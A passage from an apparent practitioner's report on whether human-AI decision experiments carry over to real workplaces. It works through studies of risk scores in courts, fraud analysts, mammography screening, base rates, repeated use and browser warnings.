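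Some of Collins's examples involve an AI that doesn't exist. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants saw a picture of a meal and chose an ingredient to replace so that it contained less carbohydrate. They believed an AI was advising them, but the researchers had written the advice so that it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants who suspected deception were less likely to go along with the group. Similarly, a crowd worker who doubts that the AI is real may follow it less than an employee would follow a working product. The same people take part in many online studies, so one team's deception can make them suspicious of the next team's real AI.

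Other studies misrepresent how good the AI is, which is likely to increase reliance. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that a model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which this was true. In a later phase, they reversed some of its predictions, and the advice participants saw was right only 58.3% of the time. They were studying anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first suggestion. Collins objects that the participants had good reason to trust the model. Somebody who is right 65% of the time alone should follow advice that is 85% accurate but ignore advice that is 58% accurate. A participant who followed the model's advice may have been reasoning well from false information.

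Rastogi and colleagues defend the design as realistic because a model can perform worse on new cases than on the cases used to develop it. This is a fair point for an office in its first weeks with a tool, when the vendor has quoted an accuracy figure from somebody else's claims and nobody has checked it. The experiment is a poor guide to an office that has tested the tool on its own files and told staff the result.

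Simulating the AI also has practical advantages. Buçinca and colleagues wanted to control how often it made mistakes and of what kind, which a real model rarely allows. Simulation can also make a study safer. To test how many AI errors doctors catch, researchers can insert the errors into old cases rather than let a faulty system advise on current patients. Collins accepts that many research teams once could not build a suitable system, but thinks that language models have weakened this excuse. Marcoccia and colleagues kept some control with a real model in the film quiz by choosing questions that it tended to get wrong.

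### Risk scores in criminal courts

US courts provide a case in which laboratory participants and professionals differed in almost every respect discussed so far. Many American judges receive a risk score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. The scores have moderate predictive power. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review in which six pretrial instruments scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

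In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had workers on Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks, make such predictions about real defendants. Even when shown the risk score, participants predicted less accurately than the score alone. Caplin and colleagues add that the participants could not effectively judge the accuracy of either the algorithm or their own predictions. A court that applied this result directly to judges might conclude that they only make a good score's predictions worse.

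A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, pointed the other way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first hearings. In each, the judge either released the defendant on a signature, with nothing to pay, or required cash bail. A formula turned the risk scores into a recommendation for one or the other, and the judge saw the recommendation in about half of the cases. Their counts give these shares:

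| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the formula recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Matched when it recommended a signature | 85% | 89% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4. The judge still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail and required cash bail about as often as before.

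To test whether decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have caused no trouble after release on a signature. Nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done under that alternative. Let *m* be the unknown share of all defendants who would have caused no trouble if released on a signature. The share who wrongly faced cash bail is *m* minus the share who were released on a signature and caused no trouble, which the records show. Because the researchers randomised who saw the recommendation, *m* is the same on average in both groups and cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's.

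The judge's error rate did not change significantly when the judge saw the recommendation. Automatically following the recommendation would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw it, for both missed court dates and new violent crimes. It would have imposed cash bail on too many people who would have caused no trouble. The judge therefore did better than the recommendation, unlike the people in the laboratory, who did worse than the score.

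Differences in the job help explain why. Green and Chen asked participants for a prediction, whereas a judge has to make a decision, weighing public safety against the downsides of detention. The judge in Dane County could also impose other conditions, such as monitoring or drug tests, and may have noticed things at the hearing that the score, which used only age and criminal history, left out. A judge may also have to answer publicly if a released defendant commits a violent crime, while a crowd worker risks a few cents. Reweighting the crowd workers by age or education would not have corrected for these differences.

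A judge's aims can conflict with accurate prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores in sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young offenders, whom the score rated as high risk. Courts have long treated youth as grounds for a lighter sentence. A participant in an experiment whose bonus depends on accuracy would lose money by showing the same leniency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk scores have had at most modest effects on decisions before trial and at sentencing, and that judges often overrule them.

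The Dane County result has its own problem with external validity, because only one judge took part. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that this judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all cases alike might ignore a score that is missing half the time, and might follow it more if it came with every file. Raji and Liu suggest that judges may also respond less after seeing many high-risk warnings or many visible errors. The trial is strong evidence about that judge under that arrangement, but it doesn't show how a courthouse full of judges would use the score every day.

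### Signs of trouble and data to request

A difference between participants and staff deserves attention if the effect varied with that trait in the experiment. If all the participants were alike in that trait, the experiment can't show whether the effect depends on it, so an employer has to look for indirect evidence.

| Difference | Sign that it may change the effect | Ask the experimenters for | Collect in the office |
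|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The best participants gained little or got worse | Each person's accuracy without AI | Audit results for each handler |
| Calibration | Participants' confidence was far from their accuracy | Confidence ratings for each case | Handlers' own estimates of how often audits will uphold them |
| Incentives | Participants had little to gain by checking the AI | The exact payment rule and time spent on each case | Bonus targets, and what happens after a mistake |
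| Beliefs about the AI | Researchers simulated it or misstated its accuracy | What participants were told, and how many doubted it | What the vendor and managers tell staff |
| Aims and discretion | Participants made predictions but staff make decisions | The instructions and scoring rule | Reasons that handlers give for overruling a recommendation |

The most useful item is a record of each participant's choices that shows separately how often they followed right and wrong advice. The office can use this record to check several rows of the table at once and recalculate the effect for its own mix of people, but the record may be hard to get. Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, reports that he found open data for fewer than one in ten of the papers he had read and that most of the researchers he emailed never replied.

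The office can fill in its half of the table without installing anything. For a few weeks, handlers could note how sure they are of each decision on claims that auditors will later review. Comparing those notes with the audits would show how accurate and well calibrated the staff are before they start using AI.

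## Comparing the task, the mix of cases and the measure of success

An office that has adjusted a forecast for its staff still has to compare its work with the task in the experiment. The same people can gain a lot from an AI system on one task and nothing on another. Even on a single task, the result depends on how many of the cases contain what people are looking for, and on how the researchers measured success.

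### Gains and losses by task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis with the widest comparison of tasks, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

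| People with AI, compared with | Tasks | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | Decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | Creation | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as "fraud" or "not fraud". In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The estimated gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

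The losses in decision tasks are measured against the better of the person or the AI working alone, which was often the AI. Compared with people working alone, people with AI did better on average. An insurer that must keep a human decision-maker for legal reasons should look mainly at the comparison with people alone, while one that could automate the decision needs both comparisons.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks did better because they include a lot of routine work that people can hand to the AI, such as filling in the standard parts of a document. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made a complete decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

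One of the experiments in the meta-analysis isolates the effect of the task unusually well. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for several tasks, including these two:

| Share correct | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

On the hotel review task, AI help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have gained another 4 by copying the AI every time. On the bird task, AI help added 9 points, and people with AI beat the AI alone by 17. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. The wider data fit this explanation. On average, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but did worse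 than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

Before buying an AI system, a claims office can find out which of these cases it resembles by comparing its handlers' unaided decisions with the AI's on a few hundred old claims with known outcomes. If the AI is clearly better, the office should expect its handlers to make better decisions with the AI's advice, but to overrule some of that advice wrongly.

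All of those experiments predate most workplace use of language models. The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison.

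The update found that AI helped people more where the AI alone was better than people alone, which was mainly in decision tasks. People using AI can therefore do better than unaided people on these tasks but worse than the AI alone. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, a difference that the 2024 analysis had not found. Crowd workers and professionals usually did different tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately, so this difference may not mean that crowd experiments understate the benefit for employees. Smaller experiments reported larger effects, which is a common sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

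"Decision" and "creation" are still broad categories. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) reports that participants using Microsoft's Copilot did better on a planning task and on questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, but no better at writing a poem or a reflection. The plan, poem and reflection were all open-ended writing, yet the gain was significantly larger for the plan than for the other two.

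Professionals' gains from AI also vary between tasks within their own field. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks, in which AI help raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale. It also raised participants' earnings per minute, a measure of speed, by $0.83 on ordinary tasks but by only $0.18 on agentic tasks, which involve several steps with software tools. The p-value for the smaller figure, 0.48, implies a 95% interval of roughly −$0.32 to $0.68, so the experiment can't show whether AI helped with agentic tasks. AI agents have improved a great deal since, so the gap may have narrowed.

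An office should therefore list what its handlers do all day and match each activity to the nearest task in the experiment. Suppose AI advice cut the time for a coverage decision by 15%, and handlers spend 20% of their day on such decisions. The office would save 3% of the working day on those decisions, but the tool could also change the time spent on the phone calls, letters and file reading that make up the rest. The experiment did not measure those activities, so they are an overlap problem, like the marine specialists whom nobody had studied.

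### When a proxy task points the wrong way

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether a proxy task leads to the same conclusions as the real task. They showed crowd workers 24 photographs of meals, with the output of a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients.

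In the proxy task, 183 participants predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. Researchers commonly use such tasks to test whether people understand an AI system. In the decision task, 102 other participants judged the fat content themselves. Some had no help from the AI, some saw only its recommendation, and some saw its recommendation with an explanation.

Both groups rated two styles of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

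| | Proxy task: predict the AI's answer | Decision task: judge the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Style that most participants trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Style that most participants preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Overall accuracy with the two styles | The same (64% with each) | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
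| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A company that relied on the proxy task would have chosen the similar meals because people liked them, but participants making real judgements preferred the ingredient lists. That preference was also a poor guide to performance, because when the AI was wrong, people were 15 points less accurate with the ingredient lists, which they trusted more.

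The better style for an office may depend on how often its AI is right. When the AI was right, participants were correct 78% of the time with similar meals and 81% with ingredients, a difference that could easily be chance. Taking those figures at face value, the two styles give equal accuracy if the AI is right on about 83% of cases:

0.83 × 78 + 0.17 × 63 ≈ 0.83 × 81 + 0.17 × 48 ≈ 75%.

The similar meals are better when the AI is less accurate. They lead by about 6 points when the AI is right half the time.

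Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because the proxy task makes people study the explanations, whereas people with a decision to make concentrate on the decision. In a follow-up that supports this, they asked 11 people, most of them graduate students, to think aloud while doing the decision task. Eight preferred the similar meals, as participants in the proxy task had. Talking about the explanations probably made people pay more attention to them. The same could happen when a vendor demonstrates a tool and asks a few handlers to comment on each screen.

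Judging photographs for a few dollars is still a toy experiment, even though it is closer to real use than predicting the AI's answer. The results give an office a reason to distrust satisfaction ratings, but they can't show which explanation would help with insurance claims.

### Fraud review with the same three analysts

Professionals working on real cases can also give different answers in two versions of a study. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) worked with three fraud analysts who reviewed payments for a large online retailer. The retailer's software gave each payment a risk score and sent the uncertain ones to the analysts. The researchers tested whether the analysts decided better when they saw the score, and whether it helped to add an explanation listing the six details that most influenced the score.

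Three years later, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues) repeated the experiment with the same analysts, retailer and risk model. The new experiment used payments the analysts had not seen before and removed several simplifications.

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
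| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Choices | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of correct decisions | Accuracy and error rates | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random details, and irrelevant ones such as the seconds in a timestamp |
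| Accuracy without the score | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy with the score | 51.0% | 82.2% |

In the earlier study, seeing the score made the analysts about 25% faster but cut their accuracy by 11 points, to roughly the level of a coin toss. In the later study, seeing the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points.

The change in the fraud rate explains only part of the difference. In the earlier study, analysts without the score caught 35.9% of the frauds and approved 84.3% of the legitimate payments. With 15% fraud, those rates give an accuracy of

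0.15 × 35.9 + 0.85 × 84.3 ≈ 77%,

which is almost exactly what the later study measured. The same calculation for analysts with the score gives 72%, well below the 82% in the later study. Adjusting for the fraud rate therefore predicts how accurate the analysts were without help, but gets the direction of the score's effect wrong. The option to escalate may have changed how they used the score, and by the second study they had more practice with this kind of experiment. Chance probably contributed too, since the 11-point fall has a margin of error of about 10 points.

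Accuracy is also a poor measure of this job. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition of the later study. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated how much revenue the analysts' mistakes cost, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned:

loss = Σ (cost of each mistake) / Σ (value of each legitimate payment).

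The costs came from the data and from talking to the analysts. Blocking a legitimate $100 payment costs $80 on average, because half the customers find another way to pay and only one in ten stops buying from the retailer. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300, which includes the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud. A legitimate $100 payment is worth $400, counting the customer's expected future purchases. If all payments were the same size, approving everything would be 85% accurate but would lose about 13% of the possible revenue.

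| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79 s |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 66 s |
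| Score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 58 s |
| Score and random explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62 s |

TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME are three common methods for estimating how much each detail influenced a model's score.

The score raised accuracy by almost 6 points but barely changed the revenue lost, because analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments, which is the cheaper kind of mistake, but caught about the same share of frauds. The mismatch between accuracy and revenue is even clearer with LIME, which had the highest accuracy in the table and also the largest loss, although the differences between explanations were not statistically significant.

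The score saved time more by reducing escalations than by helping analysts read faster. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for every escalated payment to allow for the senior analyst's work. Escalations fell by 3.7 percentage points, which accounts for 0.037 × 600 ≈ 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. An experiment without an escalation button would have missed most of this saving, as well as the risk that analysts with a score stop passing on cases that deserve a second look.

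None of the three explanation methods reduced the revenue lost. With two of them, analysts were significantly slower than with the score alone, by about 14 and 16 seconds. The placebo explanations gave similar results to the real ones, but analysts still reported more confidence in their decisions with the real explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the earlier study, by Jesus and colleagues, found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but that study reported no such gain. Explanations raised accuracy from 51% to between 57% and 60%, a difference that could have been chance, and analysts did best with the payment details alone.

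The later study is closer to the job, but it has serious limits. It had only three analysts, so the researchers could randomise the payments but not the people. All three worked first without the score, then with it, and then with each explanation in turn, so the effects of the information can't be separated from those of practice and fatigue. They saw TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations that didn't help. Each condition included only about 75 frauds, so a difference in the share caught has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed an effect of the explanations, good or bad, on the analysts' ability to catch fraud. The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions, which they said was an important difference from their normal work.

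Both studies belong in the most realistic category of Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy. An office that finds a study of professionals in its own industry should still check the share of positive cases, the options participants had and how the researchers scored mistakes.

### What a flag is worth at different base rates

Researchers raise the base rate because, if one claim in 200 is fraudulent, a participant who reviews 40 claims will probably see no fraud. A half-and-half mix gives the researchers plenty of frauds to analyse, but it also makes the same AI's warnings more likely to be correct than they would be at the real rate.

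Take an AI system with a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of frauds, and a specificity of 90%, which means that it leaves 90% of honest claims unflagged. If *p* is the base rate, the share of flags that are correct is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

For 10,000 claims, this gives:

| Base rate | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
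| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 850 | 61% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 995 | 4% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the system as 90% accurate in all three rows. In an experiment where half the cases are fraudulent, it is sensible for a participant to learn to trust every flag. A handler who did the same in an office where 0.5% of cases are fraudulent would wrongly suspect 22 honest customers for every fraud caught. Handlers who see mostly false alarms may also stop reading the alarms, an effect that grows with repeated use.

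An office can correct for the base rate if the experimenters report results separately for positive and negative cases. Suppose that the online experiment's 8-point gain came from a task in which half of the claims were fraudulent. AI advice raised the share of frauds that participants caught from 50% to 70%, but lowered the share of honest claims that they approved from 90% to 86%. The average effect in the experiment is

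0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−4) = 8 points.

If only 5% of the office's claims are fraudulent, the effect on accuracy is

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × (−4) = −2.8 points.

The advice would lower accuracy at any base rate below about 17%, even if the handlers behaved exactly like the participants.

Whether the office should then reject the tool depends on what the mistakes cost. With the advice, handlers catch one more fraud in every 100 claims and query 3.8 more honest claims. If a missed fraud costs $5,000 and a needless query costs $500, the office saves 5,000 − 3.8 × 500 = $3,100 per 100 claims, even though its accuracy falls. The experiment's headline figure would have led the office to the right decision here, but only by luck.

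This correction assumes that people catch the same share of frauds however rare fraud is. But people tend to miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, partly because they get used to answering "no". Researchers who assemble a set of frauds and honest claims may also choose clear examples of each, whereas an office receives many claims that fall in between.

The relevant base rate of fraud is the rate among the cases people review. At the online retailer, software approved 82% of payments and declined 3%, so the analysts saw mainly those in between. If the claims office installs a similar filter, its handlers will see a higher share of frauds than before, and the remaining cases will be harder.

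### Mammograms in the laboratory and the clinic

Breast screening has a base rate close to the one in the bottom row of the table, with roughly 5 to 8 cancers for every 1,000 women screened. Researchers usually test new tools in reader studies, in which radiologists read old mammograms with known outcomes. At 5 cancers per 1,000, a natural sample would need 20,000 mammograms to include 100 cancers, so researchers add extra cancer cases to the set.

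In 2008, the radiologist David Gur and colleagues tested whether radiologists perform the same in laboratory studies as they do at work. Nine experienced radiologists read an enriched set that included mammograms they had previously read in the clinic. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic, and their performance had varied less from one radiologist to another. Comparing a tool with their laboratory performance would therefore have set a lower standard than comparing it with their performance at work.

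Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, became common in American clinics after early studies suggested that it could help radiologists find cancers they would have missed. In 2015, the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 screening mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found cancer at about the same rate either way. The 107 radiologists who had worked both ways detected a smaller share of cancers when they used the software. The study was not randomised, so differences between clinics may have biased the comparison, but it found no sign of the expected benefit.

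Newer AI has done better in the field. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

| | Computer-aided detection in US clinics: without | With | MASAI: without AI | With AI |
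|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The two studies' sensitivities can't be compared because their screening intervals and follow-up periods differed. In MASAI's AI group, screening found 29% more cancers and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

The trial's latest results, from January 2026, also count the cancers that appeared between screenings. These matter because finding more cancers is useful only if it prevents harm later. There were 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This showed that AI screening was no worse by the trial's standard, but the reduction could have been due to chance.

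The choice of outcome again affects the conclusion. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings. The two groups were almost the same size, so most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused trouble. Both kinds count as successes when sensitivity is calculated, and the trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die in the AI group.

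MASAI tested the AI at the real base rate of cancer, on women whose care depended on the result, so it avoids the main weaknesses of a reader study. The trial also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, so it doesn't prove that better software alone made the difference. Both generations of software had looked promising on collections of old mammograms, but a hospital could not have used those results to tell which one would help its radiologists find more cancers.

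## Allowing for repeated use

Most experiments stop after a few dozen cases, whereas an employee may use an AI system on thousands. Over that time, people may learn when the AI tends to be wrong, get into the habit of accepting whatever it recommends, or stop reading its advice. They may also become better or worse at doing the work without it. An effect measured in a single session includes very little of these changes.

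### Four effects of the same tool

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate these changes. The effects can be illustrated by how accurate handlers in the claims office would be on a day three months after a tool arrives, under four different histories. In Y₀₁, for instance, the 0 means that handlers had no advice on earlier claims, and the 1 means that they have advice on today's. The percentages are invented.

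| Advice on all earlier claims? | Advice on today's claim? | Symbol | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Y₀₀ | 60% |
| No | Yes | Y₀₁ | 68% |
| Yes | Yes | Y₁₁ | 64% |
| Yes | No | Y₁₀ | 57% |

The four effects are differences between these averages:

immediate effect = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀ = 8 points

habituation effect = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ = −4 points

global effect = Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ = 4 points

skilling effect = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ = −3 points

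The immediate effect is what advice does for people who have never had it, and a one-session experiment comes closest to measuring this. The habituation effect is the difference months of earlier use make to people who have advice today. Adding the two gives the global effect, which compares having the tool all along with never having it. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool usually needs the global effect. The skilling effect is how past use changes people's work once the tool is gone, so a negative value means they have lost skill.

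An office that tested its tool by switching it off for a day would overstate the tool's benefit. Accuracy would fall by 7 points, from 64% to 57%, but handlers who had never used the tool would be right 60% of the time. The tool therefore adds only 4 points, and the other 3 are skill that the handlers lost by using it.

The immediate and habituation effects can have opposite signs. If advice confuses people at first but helps them once they learn to use it, a short experiment could lead an office to reject a useful tool. Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before such a tool affects actual decisions. In the opposite case, an early benefit fades because people either follow the AI too readily or start to ignore it. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the two effects alone, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing the users.

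A change in the global effect doesn't always come from habituation. Suppose that advice raised accuracy by 10 points on the tool's first day and that the global effect three months later is 4 points. Habituation could account for 4 points of the 6-point fall. The other 2 points could come from a drop in the immediate effect from 10 to 8, perhaps because all the handlers gained experience and needed less help. An office can separate these causes only if some handlers start using the tool later than others, as in a staggered design.

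Few researchers have looked for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after people lost access. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions, fewer than a claims handler who decides 20 claims a day would make in two days.

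### When researchers randomise case by case

In 52 of the 274 trials, the researchers randomised decisions instead of people or groups, so participants typically had advice on some cases and not on others, as the Dane County judge did. This design gives each person only part of the exposure they would have in a full rollout, so habits that depend on exposure develop only partway.

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for three simple models of behaviour. In the formulas below, *s* is the share of cases with advice, *q* is the share of cases the AI gets right, and *b* is how strongly past exposure can change the chance that a person follows the advice. The example assumes that *s* is 0.5, *q* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2. A negative error means that the study makes the tool look less useful than it would be in a full rollout.

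| What happens with repeated use | Error in a long study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growing over-reliance: people follow the AI more, whether or not it is right | −(1 − *s*)(2*q* − 1)*b* | −6 points |
| Alert fatigue: people follow the AI less as they see it make mistakes | +(1 − *s*)(2*q* − 1)(1 − *q*)*b* | +1.2 points |
| Gradual calibration: people follow the AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong | −(1 − *s*)*b* | −10 points |

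In this model, over-reliance makes the tool look worse in the study than it would be in full use, because the chance of agreeing with the AI doesn't depend on whether the AI is right. Nobody can therefore be more accurate than a better-than-chance AI, and following it more often always improves accuracy. Skilled staff may not fit this model. If handlers are right 90% of the time alone and the AI is right 80% of the time, copying it on every claim would lower their accuracy by 10 points. A case-by-case study would capture only part of that loss and would make the tool look too good.

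The three models also assume no skilling effect. If using the tool has made handlers worse at unaided work, this lowers their results on the cases without advice and makes the tool look more helpful than it is. If colleagues don't influence one another, randomising people avoids both problems, because some handlers always have the tool and others never do. However, it doesn't separate the immediate effect from habituation.

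### The share of cases with advice

Raji and Liu model how the share of cases with advice could change a judge's decisions. Suppose a judge who prefers to treat all cases alike follows a recommendation that conflicts with the judge's own view with probability 0.3 plus 0.4 times the share of earlier cases that came with a recommendation. The judge then follows 70% of these conflicting recommendations if every case comes with advice, and 50% if half do. If following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants given cash bail by 20 points, the measured effect is 14 points with full exposure and 10 points with half.

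If a judge can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, the error is reversed, and an experiment that shows recommendations in half the cases overstates the effect of showing them in all cases.

Raji and Liu applied their models to the Dane County data, with simulated judges in place of the real one. For some groups of defendants, changing how the recommendations were distributed among the judges changed the estimated effect up to tenfold, while for others it made little difference. The simulated judges behaved as the models required, so these results only show how large the problem could have been in Dane County. The researchers who ran the original trial had found no sign that advice in one case affected the next. Raji and Liu object that the trial researchers' test reshuffled the order of the cases but kept the share of cases with advice constant, so it could not detect whether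 that share had an effect.

In the claims office, a pilot with advice on one claim in five may therefore not predict what happens when every claim comes with advice. A pilot that gives a fifth of the handlers advice on all their claims comes closer.

### Browser security warnings

Web browsers warned people about dangerous sites long before most offices had AI advice, and browser makers can record how people respond. A browser shows a certificate warning when it can't confirm a website's identity. The cause may be an attack or just a badly configured site, and the user can leave or click through.

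In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues had 100 people look up information in a laboratory. When the participants tried to reach their banks' websites, they saw certificate warnings, and most clicked through. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues later repeated the study with a more representative sample. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt compared such laboratory results with more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed to ordinary users in May and June 2013.

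| Browser | Setting | Certificate warnings clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | Laboratory, Sunshine and colleagues | 90% |
| Firefox 3 | Laboratory, Sunshine and colleagues | 55% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | Laboratory, Sunshine and colleagues | 90% |
| Firefox 3.5 | Laboratory, Sotirakopoulos and colleagues | 80% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | Laboratory, Sotirakopoulos and colleagues | 72% |
| Firefox in 2013 | Field | 33.0% |
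| Chrome in 2013 | Field | 70.2% |

People heeded the browsers' warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) even more often. They clicked through only 9% to 23% of these, depending on the browser and the type of warning.

Habituation can't explain why people were more careful in the field. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often, which should have made field users more careless than people in a single laboratory session. Habituation may explain part of Chrome's high click-through rate, because Chrome showed the warning again on every visit to a site, while Firefox saved the user's acceptance by default.

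Lack of realism explains some of the gap. More than 40% of participants in the Sotirakopoulos study said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In 2007, Schechter and colleagues tested realism more directly by asking some of their 57 participants to log in to a bank site with their own passwords and others to play a role with fake ones. Of those who used their own passwords, 36% clicked through, compared with 53% of all participants, and the difference between them and the role-players was statistically significant. The 36% is close to Firefox's 33% in the field, though the browsers differed.

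The design of the warning mattered at least as much. In the Sunshine study, the share of participants who clicked through was 35 percentage points lower with Firefox 3 than with Firefox 2, in the same setting. Most of the warnings that laboratory researchers had criticised were gone by 2013, some because browser makers had responded to the criticism. When Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. The fairest comparison between laboratory and field uses versions of Firefox with similar warnings, which 55% to 80% of users clicked through in the laboratory and 33% in the field. Realism probably accounts for much of that gap, but the warnings were not identical, and the field users were visiting all kinds of sites, not just their banks.

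### Phishing training

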